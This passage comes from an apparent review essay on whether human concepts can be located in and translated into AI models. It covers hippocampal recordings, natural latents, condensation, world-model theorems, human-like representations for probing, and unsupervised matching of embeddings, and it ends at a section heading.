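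In the two studies, the image classifier gave more weight to appearance than people do, and the language models gave more weight to category. Their different training material is the obvious explanation, but the networks also differed in size, design and age.

### Teaching a network human similarities

*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) reports a more specific gap. Human concepts form a hierarchy, and vision networks did not represent all of its levels well. People recognise, for example, that two poodles are more alike than a poodle and a beagle, and also that a poodle has more in common with a trout than with a sofa. Gröger and colleagues found a similar gap between networks, which agree more about close neighbours than about the arrangement as a whole, though the two studies measured different things.

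The researchers used human judgements to reduce the gap. Because people can judge only a tiny share of all possible sets of images, the team first trained a "teacher" network to imitate the available human choices. They then used the teacher to generate similarities for a much larger collection of images, and adjusted several existing vision networks to match them. The adjusted networks came closer to human judgements on a range of similarity tasks, including a new set of choices at different levels of the hierarchy, and better matched how uncertain people were. On ordinary machine-learning tests, they also generalised better and were more accurate on unfamiliar kinds of images.

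That improvement suggests that the human hierarchy is useful and not just a quirk of human taste. If so, we might expect capable networks to learn it without help, but these had not learned all of it. The method also changes a network instead of explaining it, so we can't use the adjusted copy to find out which categories governed the original network's behaviour.

### Recordings from the human hippocampus

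Choices between objects are only indirect evidence of a person's concepts. Researchers can record single neurons in a few patients with severe epilepsy, who have electrodes in the hippocampus so that doctors can find where their seizures begin. Some of these patients agree to listen to stories during the recordings, which don't blur together the activity of many neurons as functional MRI does.

In one such study, described in the University of Oxford's *The neural code for semantics during language comprehension*, Franch and colleagues recorded hundreds of neurons. The distance between the activity patterns for two words was related to the difference in the words' meanings. Language models that take context into account matched the neurons better than Word2Vec's static embeddings did. *Alignment of brain embeddings and artificial contextual embeddings in natural language* also found that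 contextual vectors captured the geometry of brain activity better than static ones, this time in the frontal cortex of three other patients. The match was good enough to predict the response to a word left out of the fitting, based on that word's relations to other words.

*Polysemanticity in Human Hippocampal Neurons* (Yan and Hayden, 2026) describes a larger set of recordings, from 498 neurons in 15 patients. The patients listened to six podcast stories totaling 7,346 words and 47 minutes. Distances between the neural patterns for nouns correlated with distances between the vectors for those nouns in GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The correlation grew as the researchers included more neurons. In simulated neurons that each responded to only one concept, it stayed near zero no matter how many were included.

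Most of the patients' neurons responded to several unrelated kinds of words. The researchers sorted the neurons' activity into 13 groups. The preferred words were closer in meaning than chance would predict in only one group, and further apart in four. Looking for a concept in a single neuron would therefore work as poorly in these patients as it usually does in a neural network.

A neuron's preferences also changed from story to story in all 15 patients, but the arrangement of the words partly persisted. For nouns that appeared in two stories, the neural distances in one story correlated with those in the other at 0.206 on average, compared with about zero for mismatched words. This correlation helps estimate how closely any model could match the recordings. If the differences between stories were all noise, even a perfect model of the underlying distances would correlate only about √0.206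 ≈ 0.45 with the recordings from one story. A modest match between such recordings and a language model could therefore reflect limited data as much as different concepts.

Yan and Hayden also looked for the hexagonal pattern of grid cells in these neurons' responses across a space of word meanings, but didn't find it. This is unsurprising in the hippocampus, especially for a space with far more than two dimensions. The analysis also relied on responses to 50,000 nouns that the researchers predicted from GPT-2's vectors, so the layout they describe must partly reflect GPT-2's own.

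Brains and language models may also use context in similar ways to interpret a word. In *Attention is all you need (in the brain)*, Katlowitz, Belanger and colleagues (2025) proposed that the neural response to a word is a weighted sum of the usual responses to that word and to the words around it, which is close to what attention does in a transformer. The weights corresponded to a language model's attention weights, a result that *Open reviews* (2026) highlights in its assessment of the study. However, similar weights don't require a similar mechanism, because two systems that both need to work out what "bank" means in a sentence will have to draw on the same nearby words.

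### One arrangement, two sets of directions

Of these studies, the one closest to the problem of translation involves bilingual people. Yan (2026), in *The tower that never fell*, describes recordings from the hippocampus of four patients who had learned English and Spanish by about the age of five. All four listened to matched stories and podcasts in both languages. Two of them also read 99 phrases aloud and held conversations, according to Dolan (2026) in *Bilingual brains use a shared neural map to translate meaning across languages*. A few percent of the neurons responded similarly to a word and its translation, but most responded to quite different words in the two languages. Even so, words that were close together in the English arrangement usually had translations that were close together in the Spanish one.

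The same neurons produced both arrangements, but along different directions, as if one were a rotated copy of the other. As an invented example, suppose the activity for "dog" is (3, 1), the activity for "door" is (0, 1), and a probe detects animals by reading the first number. If the Spanish arrangement is rotated by a quarter turn, "perro" is at (−1, 3) and "puerta" is at (−1, 0). The two words are still 3 apart, but their first numbers are the same, so the probe can't distinguish them.

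*Shared neural geometries for bilingual semantic representations*, the preprint of the study, reports that mBERT, a multilingual language model, also has one arrangement with separate directions for each language. The brain's arrangement and mBERT's were similar, but spelling affected mBERT's more, so "universe" and "universo" were close partly because they look alike. English and Spanish have many such pairs, which makes them an easier test of shared meaning than English and Mandarin would be. The study also had only four patients, one of whom was under general anaesthesia after surgeons had removed part of the temporal lobe.

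The shared arrangement was still good enough that the researchers could rotate the English patterns to predict the neural response to a Spanish word they had left out. But they knew which English and Spanish words meant the same thing. Someone comparing a person's concepts with a network's has no such list of matches for the concepts that are hardest to name.

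## When can one mind's concepts be translated into another's?

The researchers who studied bilingual patients could start from pairs of words with the same meaning. With a person and a network, we can often check only whether the two make the same predictions, and even if they do, their concepts may differ. As the philosopher W. V. O. Quine famously argued, two theories can agree on every possible observation and still describe the world with entirely different hidden variables.

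A bent coin is enough to show the problem. Alice assumes that the coin has a fixed bias, a hidden chance of heads that could be anything from 0 to 1 with equal probability, and she updates her estimate after every flip. Bob has no such variable. He counts h heads in n flips and puts the chance of heads on the next flip at

(h + 1) / (n + 2)

After three heads in four flips, this gives 4/6, or about 67%. Alice's calculation gives the same answer as Bob's here and after any other sequence of flips, so you couldn't tell from their predictions that Alice has a concept of bias and Bob doesn't.

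In practice, though, people seem to share concepts easily. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) points out that babies learn new words from a handful of examples. That is too few to single out one meaning among all the possible ones, so a baby must have narrowed down the candidates before hearing the word. The paper also cites the convergence between neural networks, although later work found that networks agree more about neighbours than about distances.

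Wentworth's explanation is the natural abstraction hypothesis. Wentworth describes abstraction as summarising the information in one part of the world that is relevant far away. A driver ten miles from a closed bridge needs to know that it is closed, but not where each barrier stands. These summaries are usually tiny compared with what they summarise. According to the hypothesis, most human concepts are such summaries, and a wide range of minds will arrive at roughly the same ones.

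### Two agents and two parts of the world

Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can be sure that Bob's model contains her concept, whatever hidden variables he uses. They divide some of the data into two parts, X₁ and X₂, and assume that Alice and Bob assign the same probability to every combination of the two. Alice and Bob may disagree about everything else.

Each of them also has a latent variable, written Λ, that explains all the dependence between the parts. This condition is called mediation:

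P(X₁, X₂ | Λ) = P(X₁ | Λ) × P(X₂ | Λ)

In other words, for someone who already knows Λ, seeing X₁ is no further help in predicting X₂.

The other condition is redundancy, which means that either part alone is enough to work out the variable:

Λ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

A natural latent is a variable that meets both conditions.

The standard example is the temperature of a gas in a sealed box. Let X₁ and X₂ be the exact positions and velocities of the molecules in two well-separated regions. Each region contains so many molecules that the temperature can be calculated very precisely from their average energy, which gives redundancy. Once the temperature is known, X₁ doesn't help predict X₂, which gives mediation.

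In *The Plan*, Wentworth (2025) explains that every collision between gas molecules multiplies any uncertainty about their velocities. So after a short time, the only quantities that still help to predict the gas are those that don't change, such as the total energy, the number of molecules and the size of the box. This is a fact about gases, so it applies equally to a person, an alien and a superintelligence, as long as their measurements are slightly imperfect.

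### Why natural latents translate

The central theorem is that a variable that satisfies mediation determines every variable that satisfies redundancy. Suppose that Bob's variable explains all the dependence between X₁ and X₂ (mediation), and that Alice can compute hers from either X₁ or X₂ alone (redundancy). When Bob's variable is fixed at one value, X₁ and X₂ are independent, so Alice's answer from X₁ is independent of her answer from X₂. But the two answers always match, and two quantities can be independent and always equal only if neither of them varies. Alice's variable therefore has only one possible value for each value of Bob's, so his determines hers.

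In the gas example, Bob might have no concept of temperature, only a list of every molecule's velocity in X₁. His list still determines the temperature. If Alice and Bob both use natural latents, Alice's latent determines Bob's and Bob's determines Alice's, so they have the same concept under different names.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Bob may use any variable that explains the dependence, including X₁ itself, because someone who knows X₁ learns nothing more about X₂ by looking at X₁ again. He could equally use X₂. If Alice's concept can be found in Bob's model whichever he uses, it must be a function of X₁ and also a function of X₂. Among the variables that explain all the dependence, natural latents are therefore the only ones that Alice can be sure of finding in every such model.

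The first half of this result doesn't require Alice's variable to explain all of the dependence between X₁ and X₂. A concept that accounts for only part of what they have in common still translates into Bob's terms, provided that it can be determined from either X₁ or X₂ alone. This helps with everyday concepts, few of which explain everything that two parts of the world share.

Real concepts meet the conditions only approximately. Wentworth and Lorell measure the errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. If mediation fails by at most ε bits and redundancy by at most δ bits, someone who knows the mediating variable has at most ε + 2δ bits of uncertainty about the redundant variable.

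### One flip or a thousand

Whether a variable is redundant can depend on how much data each part contains. Let X₁ and X₂ be single flips of Alice's coin. A head on the first flip raises the chance of a head on the second from 50% to 67%, and the bias fully explains this dependence. But one flip provides very little information about the bias. A head moves the best estimate from 0.50 to 0.67 and reduces the standard deviation only from 0.29 to 0.24.

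The bias therefore fails the redundancy condition. Bob's hidden variable can instead be whether the first flip was heads, and he can't calculate the bias from that. These two flips have no natural latent, because the only thing both reveal with the same answer every time is a constant, which can't explain why the flips are correlated.

Wentworth and Lorell's worked example uses two batches of 1,000 coin flips. The median of each batch records whether heads or tails came up more often. The two medians differ about 2% of the time, and this happens when the coin's bias is very close to one half. Someone who has seen one batch has, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the other batch's median. The bias explains all the dependence between the batches, so ε is 0, and the theorem implies that someone who knows the bias has at most 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median. A more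 careful version of the proof halves this limit.

The median translates, but it isn't a natural latent. A batch with 600 heads and one with 900 have the same median but lead to very different predictions for the next batch. The coin's bias comes closer to being a natural latent, because it can usually be estimated to within about three percentage points from 1,000 flips.

### What the theorem leaves open

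The error terms allow for imperfect mediation and redundancy, but not for disagreement about the data. A person and a capable AI may well agree about whether a cup will fall off a table, but overseers would most like to translate the concepts an AI uses for predictions that people can't make themselves.

Alice and Bob must also divide the data in the same way. Wentworth and Lorell usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, although the mathematics doesn't require this. Suppose a physicist instead takes X₁ to be the sum of the two regions' energies and X₂ to be the difference between them. She can infer the temperature from the sum but barely from the difference, so temperature is no longer redundant. Defenders of natural abstractions reply that physics gives us reason to divide by location, because things mostly affect what is near them. This is a good reply for gases but less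 convincing for text, where the parts could be words, documents or topics.

Even when both assumptions hold, the theorem shows only that a function from Bob's variable to Alice's exists. Bob might store the temperature encrypted with a fixed, very strong cipher. His variable would still fully determine the temperature, but Alice might never find the function. A linear probe can detect only a tiny fraction of the functions the theorem allows.

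The theorem also doesn't show where the variable is. Bob's variable includes everything he uses to explain the dependence, which in a network could be thousands of activations spread over many layers. Wentworth lists this among the open problems in *The Plan*, noting that natural latents specify what information a mind has to pass along but reveal much less about how the mind represents it.

The guarantee also applies in only one direction. It ensures that Bob's model contains Alice's redundant concepts, but Bob may have other concepts that she can't express.

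### Location, diamond and wellbeing

For the location of Lyon, the two parts could be two large, separate collections of articles that mention the city. Either collection is enough to work out roughly where Lyon is. The collections also share other things, such as mentions of silk and the same football club, but any model that fully explains what they have in common must contain Lyon's rough location in some form. This fits the finding that probes can recover broad geography from language models and even from static word embeddings.

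Diamond, as a kind of material, also fits the theorem's conditions well. A chip from either end of a gemstone reveals the same arrangement of carbon atoms. Once you know that arrangement, the temperature and a few other shared properties, the movements of atoms at one end reveal almost nothing about those at the other. But the agent in Arbital's example has to maximise the amount of diamond, which fails the redundancy condition because a chip doesn't reveal the size of the stone. An overseer could still calculate the amount by translating "is this diamond?" for many small regions and adding up the answers. The theorem doesn't help decide whether diamond made of carbon-14 should count.

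For wellbeing, the parts could be two separate months of a person's life. A single smile, like a single coin flip, is weak evidence, but a whole month gives a fair estimate. However, several concepts fit. The two months might reveal how pleasant the person's experiences are, how far their desires are satisfied, and what they would tell a researcher who asked. These usually rise and fall together, and an AI's model might contain all three. The theorem doesn't determine which one people mean by wellbeing, and the choice matters most in unusual situations where the three diverge.

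### Objections to natural abstractions

A reader commenting on *The Plan* takes this worry further, arguing that some concepts depend on the kind of mind that holds them. Love, humour and probably consciousness may be natural for people but much less natural for an AI. One reply is that human minds are part of the world that an AI has to predict. Billions of people laugh at similar things, so information about what they find funny exists in many places, just as the genes of a common tree species do.

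That reply works better for predicting people than for adopting their values. The commenter argues that how people would revise their values as they learned more also depends on how their minds work. An AI could perfectly predict what people laugh at today without extending the concept of humour to new cases as people would. Another commenter distinguishes two requirements: a system must contain the human concept, and someone must be able to identify it within the system. An AI with a mind like ours is more likely to meet the first requirement, but no more likely to meet the second.

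Some critics question even the example of the gas, because a physicist has to decide which details to ignore before describing its large-scale properties, and different decisions could lead to different summaries. The definition of a natural latent gives a reason to ignore some details, which is that they don't help predict a distant region, but someone still has to choose the regions. The critics also note that current networks learn from photographs and texts that people made, so agreement between networks is weak evidence about a mind with other senses or interests.

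Commenters also complained that the theory is too simple. One felt that it lumped together importantly different things, such as a particular tree and the general concept of a tree. Another compared the search for a formula for good concepts to the search for a formula for a strong economy, which depends on many separate ideas. Natural latents are indeed coarse here, because the basic theorem treats everything that two parts share as a single variable.

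### Concepts with parts

In Sam Eisenstat's theory of condensation, a model can have many hidden variables, some more general than others. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* explains that each hidden variable has a label listing the observations it contributes to. A model's score on a group of observations is the sum of the information in each variable that contributes to any of them. This score can't be lower than the information in the observations themselves, and a good model comes close to that minimum for every group at once. *Condensation and Relevance* compares the labels to a library's card catalogue, which readers use to find the books they need for a particular question.

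For example, two newspapers might each report whether it rained yesterday and the result of their own coin toss. If there was a 50% chance of rain, each newspaper contains two bits of information, but together they contain only three because the bit about the weather is the same in both.

| Hidden variables in the model | Bits for newspaper 1 | Bits for newspaper 2 | Bits for both |
|---|---|---|---|
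| Rain, toss 1 and toss 2, kept separate | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| One variable that holds all three facts | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All of newspaper 1, plus toss 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Minimum possible | 2 | 2 | 3 |

All three models make the same predictions, but only the one that keeps rain separate reaches the minimum everywhere. The model that lumps everything together makes a reader of one newspaper also learn about the other's coin toss. The last model resembles a network that predicts each item from all the items before it. This is efficient for the first newspaper but wasteful for someone who wants only the second.

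In the summary's example, 36 points on a plane fall into four clusters within two larger groups. The best model has separate variables for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that all the clusters share. This is closer to how people think about trees, where a particular oak belongs to a species and the species to a wider class.

If two agents both reach the minimum for every group of observations, their concepts correspond. Each concept, together with the more general ones above it, determines the matching concept in the other model. *Elementary Condensation* summarizes this as the claim that any two agents who divide up the data well enough will agree on its concepts. The agreement between natural latents is the special case in which one variable contributes to all the observations.

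A perfect score is rare, because each observation must on its own reveal every variable that contributes to it. One coin flip fails this test, but one point from a tight cluster gives a fairly good estimate of the cluster's centre. Like natural latents, condensation starts from observations on which both agents agree, such as scientific instrument readings.

### Which variables does training favour?

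These theorems describe concepts that would translate if a model had them, but a trained network might organise its knowledge differently. *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) starts from a known negative result. If the hidden variables behind some data are continuous, one can convert them into independent variables that follow bell curves, rotate these by any angle and convert them back. The new variables fit the data exactly as well as the true ones, so one can't identify the true variables from the data alone.

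Zhang and colleagues therefore also consider the tendency of networks to learn simple solutions. They write every variable as +1 or −1 and measure a function's complexity by its degree, the largest number of variables it multiplies together.

In Othello, if m again stands for whose disc it is and t for whose turn it is, the disc's colour is b = mt. Since m = bt as well, a network could store either m and t or b and t without losing information. Deciding whose disc it is has degree 1 if the network stores m and t, but degree 2 if it stores b and t. For deciding the disc's colour, the degrees are reversed.

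For a single task, a general-purpose representation never reduces the total complexity, because the network can learn the answer directly. With many tasks, the network can reuse one representation, so the representation's own complexity counts only once. If there are d hidden variables, a shared representation is certain to reduce the total complexity once it simplifies the tasks by more than d² combined, which is 100 for ten variables.

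The most efficient representation depends on the mix of tasks. If every conceivable task is equally likely, gains on some tasks cancel losses on others, and all complete representations are equally good. But Zhang and colleagues prove that even a slight preference for tasks that are simple in terms of the true variables breaks the tie. As the number of tasks grows without limit, the most efficient solution recovers every true variable, though possibly in a different order or with +1 and −1 swapped. A linear probe could easily handle either change.

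This is the most encouraging result for finding concepts with probes, because it yields the variables themselves and not just some function of them. It also needs the strongest assumptions. Training must find the simplest solution, and some tasks must require only the value of one hidden variable. The network's design also matters, because if its building blocks suit a different kind of function, the simplest solution may mix the true variables together.

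The "true" variables in the proof are also the ones that make the common tasks simple. Othello-GPT represented which player each disc belonged to rather than its colour, which makes sense if that makes legal moves easier to work out. Similarly, a language model would probably represent wellbeing as a separate variable only if doing so simplified enough of its predictions.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

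Another group of theorems starts from what an agent can do. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, introduces them with the example of a thermostat. If someone connects its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater, the thermostat will keep cooling a cold room. An agent that kept succeeding after changes like this would have to track what causes what.

Richens and Everitt made this precise for agents that face a single decision. Suppose that treatment A works better for patients with a certain gene and treatment B for everyone else. Experimenters set the share of patients who have the gene, tell the agent the share but not who has it, and watch which treatment it chooses. If the agent switches from B to A when the share reaches one third, the expected gains must be equal at that point:

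1/3 × (advantage of A with the gene) = 2/3 × (advantage of B without it)

The agent therefore acts as if A's advantage were twice B's. If an agent always chooses optimally, enough experiments of this kind reveal the causal structure and probabilities of everything that affects its score, apart from rare coincidences. Small mistakes by the agent lead to small errors in the recovered model.

Richens, Everitt and Abel extended the idea to goals with many steps. If an agent does well enough across a large family of such goals, we can estimate from its choices the probability that each action leads from one state to another. The error in these estimates shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of consecutive sub-goals in each goal, so quadrupling the number of sub-goals halves the error.

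According to Levine, the theorem about single decisions doesn't show how, or even whether, the agent represents the model internally. Levine also asks whose variables the recovered model uses. In the treatment example they are the experimenters', because the experimenters chose what to change and measure. That makes the model easy to read, but it may miss concepts that the agent has and the experimenters lack. The method also requires them to know the agent's goal, because many combinations of goals and beliefs fit the same behaviour equally well.

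Experiments on trained agents show how far competence and an explicit world model can come apart. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, tested three designs on simple control problems, such as balancing a pole on a moving cart. Each design has a component that predicts how its internal representation will change after an action. Let r(s) be the representation of state s, let f be the true effect of action a, and let g be the network's prediction of that effect. In a faithful model,

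g(r(s), a) = r(f(s, a))

so predicting the next representation gives the same result as letting the world change and then representing it.

None of the trained agents solved its task with a faithful model. Two designs could earn high rewards even though their predictions were poor only a few steps ahead. When the agents worked from images of the cart and pole, their predictions became inaccurate within 30 steps, or 0.6 seconds of simulated time. In a separate simulation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider stored the true state directly and added errors only to the predictions of how it would change. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, with a score of 1, while the reward fell.

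These results don't contradict the theorems, because the theorems require success across many goals and the two successful designs learned one task at a time. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also suggest that the missing knowledge might be in the networks that choose actions and estimate rewards. If so, an overseer who examined only the component labelled "world model" would miss that knowledge.

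## Does shared structure make human concepts easier to find in a model?

Even with proof that a network contains a human concept, researchers still have to find it. If the network also organises concepts much as people do, this could help in three ways. Researchers might need fewer labelled examples to fit a probe. They might be able to match the network's concepts to human ones by structure alone, without labels. Or the features a sparse autoencoder finds might already be ones people recognise. The first has the most direct support, though mostly from networks that classify photographs.

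### Probing with fewer labels

In *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) measured how closely 491 image classifiers resembled people and how well each learned new categories from a few examples. To measure resemblance, they compared the similarities between each network's activation vectors for different images with more than 425,000 human similarity judgements. To test learning, they fitted linear probes to each network's second-to-last layer, using 1 to 80 labelled photographs for each of 100 categories.

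The five most human-like networks learned far better than the five closest to average, however many labels they had. But the five least human-like networks also did better than the average ones. Sucholutsky and Griffiths had predicted this U-shaped relation from a simple model of teaching. Suppose a teacher describes a new object by answering questions such as "Is it more like a dog or more like a car?", and the student interprets each answer using their own sense of similarity. If the two disagree on a share ε of these comparisons, each answer carries only

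C = 1 + ε log₂ ε + (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

bits of useful information, and the student needs about 1/C times as many answers as one who always agrees. That is 1.9 times as many if they disagree 10% of the time, and 8.4 times as many at 30%. At 50% the answers are worthless. Beyond that they become useful again, because a student who disagrees 90% of the time can simply reverse every answer.

This explains the benefit of resembling people better than it explains the success of the least human-like networks. The theory puts the worst point at 50% disagreement, but the statistical test put it at the average network. A network that reliably reversed human judgements would also be very odd. Perhaps a few designs happen to arrange images in an unusual but useful way. All the networks in the BEiT family scored very low for resemblance but learned well from few examples, so a low score doesn't mean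 that a network will be hard to probe.

How closely models resembled people predicted about 20% of the variation in how well they learned from one example per category. The link was weaker for greyscale pictures of clothing and weaker still for handwritten digits, which look least like the images used to measure resemblance. So a language model's human-like arrangement of animals may be a poor guide to how many labelled examples a probe for deception would need.

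Overseers also want probes that keep working on unfamiliar cases. Sucholutsky and Griffiths didn't test this for probes, but they compared how accurate the networks' own classifications remained on such cases.

| Images | Five most human-like | Five closest to average | Five least human-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs that fool most networks | 60% | 10% | 31% |
| Paintings, toys and other depictions | 62% | 39% | 51% |
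| Black-and-white sketches | 48% | 27% | 38% |

These averages are not adjusted for how good each network is in general. After Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlations they reported between resemblance and these scores were all below 0.25.

Changing how closely a network's representation resembles a human one is a better test of whether resemblance helps than comparing existing networks, which differ in many other ways. BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin, describes a method that applies a linear adjustment, fitted to human similarity judgements, to a network's representation. The adjusted networks were better at learning from few examples and at spotting anomalies. A cruder adjustment disrupted which images were close neighbours, and performance fell. So a human-like overall arrangement seems to help, as long as the network keeps its own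 local detail. The saving in labels is smaller than it looks, though, because someone has to collect the similarity judgements first.

### Learning what people value

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023) asked whether the same holds for values. They described 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or paying for a cup of coffee. Participants rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, fairness and difficulty. Other participants rated how similar the actions were.

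For each of 20 language models, the researchers then made a table of similarities between the same actions and gave it to a simple learning program. The program repeatedly chose one of ten actions and received an approximate human rating of it. After 1,000 choices from one half of the actions, it chose from the other half without feedback.

The program estimates the rating of a new action from the ratings of similar ones. In a simplified, invented example, stealing has a morality rating of 10, paying for coffee has a rating of 80, and the new action is refusing to pay a taxi driver. If the program's table gives stealing a weight of 0.8 and paying for coffee a weight of 0.2, the estimate is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 80 = 24. If the table instead groups actions by whether their descriptions mention buying something, the weights might be 0.3 and 0.7, and the estimate rises to 59.

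With more human-like tables, the program generally chose new actions that people rated more highly. The correlation was 0.63 for morality, 0.35 for fairness and 0.23 for enjoyability. Difficulty was the exception, with a correlation of −0.24 that was not statistically significant, perhaps because people differ so much in what they find difficult. As a control, Wynn and colleagues tried a table that compared only the lengths of the descriptions. With that table, the program made about 438 immoral choices per 1,000 among the new actions, compared with 18 when it used the human similarity ratings.

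Some of the correlation may reflect how capable the models are. GPT-4 had the most human-like table, and Doc2Vec, a much older method, tied for the least human-like. But when Wynn and colleagues gradually moved each model's table towards the human one, every model performed better, which general ability can't explain. However, people may judge two actions to be similar partly because both are wrong. The human table would then already contain some information about which actions are wrong, which could explain the improvement.

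The effect was much weaker when nine chat models chose the actions themselves. The correlation between resemblance and the average rating of their choices was only 0.1. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral choice, so they had little room to improve.

The correlation for morality was 0.77 when Wynn and colleagues measured similarity only between rated and new actions, but 0.50 when they measured it only among the rated ones. For anyone planning to use probes, a model's agreement with people about how new cases resemble familiar ones therefore matters more than its agreement about how familiar cases resemble each other. But overseers worry most about new cases that people can't judge, so nobody can collect the human similarity ratings needed to check that agreement.

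### Matching concepts with no labels

Suppose the distances between three items in one system are 2, 3 and 4 units, and three unnamed items in another system have the same distances between them. Only one matching preserves all the distances. For example, the item that is 2 units from one item and 3 from the other can match only the item with those same distances in the other system. But if all three items are equally far apart in both systems, all six possible matchings preserve the distances, so we can't tell from the distances which one is correct.

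Real distances never agree exactly, so a computer looks for the matching with the lowest cost:

cost = sum over all pairs of (distance in system A − distance between their partners in system B)²

In the first example, the correct matching has a mismatch score of 0, and the closest wrong matchings have a score of 2. One of these wrong matchings pairs the distance of 3 with 4 and the distance of 4 with 3. Measurement errors of about one unit could therefore give a wrong matching the lowest score.

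Regular shapes are the hardest to match. If the months form a perfect circle, 24 matchings fit equally well, because the circle can be rotated to any of 12 positions and also reversed. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* (2026) makes the same point about nine evenly spaced hues, and shows that neither more data nor a better search can identify the correct matching. A few labels are enough to identify it. Labelling January leaves two matchings and labelling April as well leaves one, so in this ideal case the shared structure reduces the number of labels needed from twelve to two.

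Irregular data can make even those labels unnecessary. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (2026) proves that structure determines a matching if and only if every rearrangement of the data changes its structure. Adding a few dense clusters in suitable places is enough to make points spread evenly over a sphere meet this condition. Human concepts are probably irregular enough to meet it too, but rearrangements that nearly preserve their structure can still cause errors. *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry* therefore proposes finding the matching that best preserves structure while giving at least half of the items a badly wrong partner. If that matching preserves structure almost perfectly, a little noise could cause it to be chosen over the correct one.

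#### Colours

In *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences*, Kawakita, Oizumi and colleagues (2023) tried to match people's judgements of colours with those of language models. They used similarity ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision, covering all pairs of 93 colours, and asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate the same pairs from the colours' web codes. They ran 500 computer searches for the best match between the people's and the models' ratings, with no information about which colour was which. For comparison, they also tested two standard formulas for colour distance.

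| Compared with typical human ratings | Correlation | Colours matched correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.77 | 91.4% |
| LAB colour formula | 0.71 | 4.3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.62 | 11.8% |
| RGB colour formula | 0.60 | 5.4% |

Chance accuracy for matching is 1.1%. The correlations for GPT-4 and the LAB formula are close, but matching almost always succeeds for one and almost always fails for the other. Representational similarity analysis measures only the correlation, so a good score doesn't guarantee that anyone could match individual concepts without labels.

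Two minds can also have concepts in common even when matching fails. Kawakita and colleagues matched only 7.5% of colours between people with typical vision and people with red-green colour blindness, but the two groups can still talk to each other about most colours.

GPT-4's ratings are also only indirect evidence about its activations. Kawakita and colleagues note that they had no access to the model's internal vectors. The prompt described the colours as ones that people had compared, so GPT-4 may have been predicting human answers from what it had read. Such predictions wouldn't show where GPT-4 represents red.

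#### Translating between text models

In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a network called vec2vec to translate one embedding model's vectors into another's. They used a million vectors from each model, taken from different texts, so the network had no matched pairs to learn from. They trained it to produce translations that a second network couldn't tell from real vectors, that returned the original vector when translated back, and that preserved the similarities between texts.

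To test vec2vec, Jha and colleagues checked whether a text's translated vector was closer to the other model's vector for that text than to its vectors for thousands of other texts. Some of the models shared an underlying design, and their vectors matched almost perfectly without translation. The results for models of different designs are more informative, because their untranslated vectors matched for almost none of the texts.

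| Texts or models | Correct matches between different designs |
|---|---|
| Questions and Wikipedia answers, as in training | 82–100% |
| Tweets | 53–100% |
| Medical records | 1–60% |
| To or from CLIP, a model trained partly on images | 0–72% |

The tweets were an easier test, with 800 candidates instead of 8,192. Vec2vec also needs a lot of data. In one case, cutting one model's share from a million vectors to 50,000 lowered accuracy from 92% to 81%, and cutting it to 10,000 lowered accuracy to 1%. Training was unstable, so Jha and colleagues ran it several times and kept the best result.

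They also tested whether translation preserves concepts. They compared each tweet's translated vector with the target model's vectors for 19 topic names and picked the closest. This gave a correct topic 24–38% of the time, about as often as when the same model produced both the tweet and topic vectors. A concept labelled in one model can therefore serve as a label in another, at least for broad topics.

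Dar (2025), in *mini-vec2vec*, found a simpler method that matched or exceeded vec2vec's accuracy with 60,000 vectors instead of 2 million. It sorts each model's vectors into clusters and matches the clusters by comparing their similarities to one another. It then describes every text by its similarity to the matched clusters, pairs texts with similar descriptions, and finds the rotation that best carries one set onto the other. It repeats the last two steps, using the rotated vectors to find better pairs. The final translation is linear, which is good news for probes. If a rotation R turns one model's vector a into the other's, then

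w · a = (Rw) · (Ra)

so rotating the weights w of a probe for the first model gives a working probe for the second, without any new labels.

Blind matching has worked beyond embedding models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) describes successful matching between the word vectors of languages as different as English and Finnish. Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025), in *It's a (Blind) Match! Towards Vision-Language Correspondence without Parallel Data*, matched image and text representations in many small problems and built an image classifier without labelled images, with better than trivial accuracy. They also developed a way to select problems likely to have a good match, so their successes don't show how often matching would work for an arbitrary set of concepts.

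All of these systems learned from human texts or photographs. None of the studies matches a model's activations with a person's brain activity, and nobody has a million recordings from one person to do it with. It would be more realistic to label concepts thoroughly in one well-studied model and translate the labels into a new one. However, any mistakes in the first model's concepts would carry over, and the method would miss any concepts that only the new model has.

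#### If only the relations agree

Most of these methods compare distances or similarities between items, but vision and language models agree less on these values than on which items are related. You et al. found the same pattern between video and text models. This may be why vec2vec worked well between text models but badly with CLIP. The text models were trained more similarly, so their distances probably agree better.

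Without distances, we can rule out fewer matchings. Suppose we know only that item A is linked to B and B is linked to C. We can identify B as the middle item, but we can't tell A from C. Large networks of concepts are rarely that symmetrical, but the models disagree about many of the links, so errors would still be likely.

The natural remedy is to use a few labeled items as reference points. Dar describes an earlier method that starts with items whose identity is known in both systems and represents every other item by its similarity to them. It needs some labels, but far fewer than one per concept.

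Agreement on relations is also more useful for some concepts than for others. If a model and a person agree on which actions are most like lying, an overseer can label a few lies and look at their neighbours in the model. But to decide where a white lie becomes a harmful one, the overseer needs to know how far apart the cases are, and the models agree least on those distances.

### Do useful features appear by themselves?

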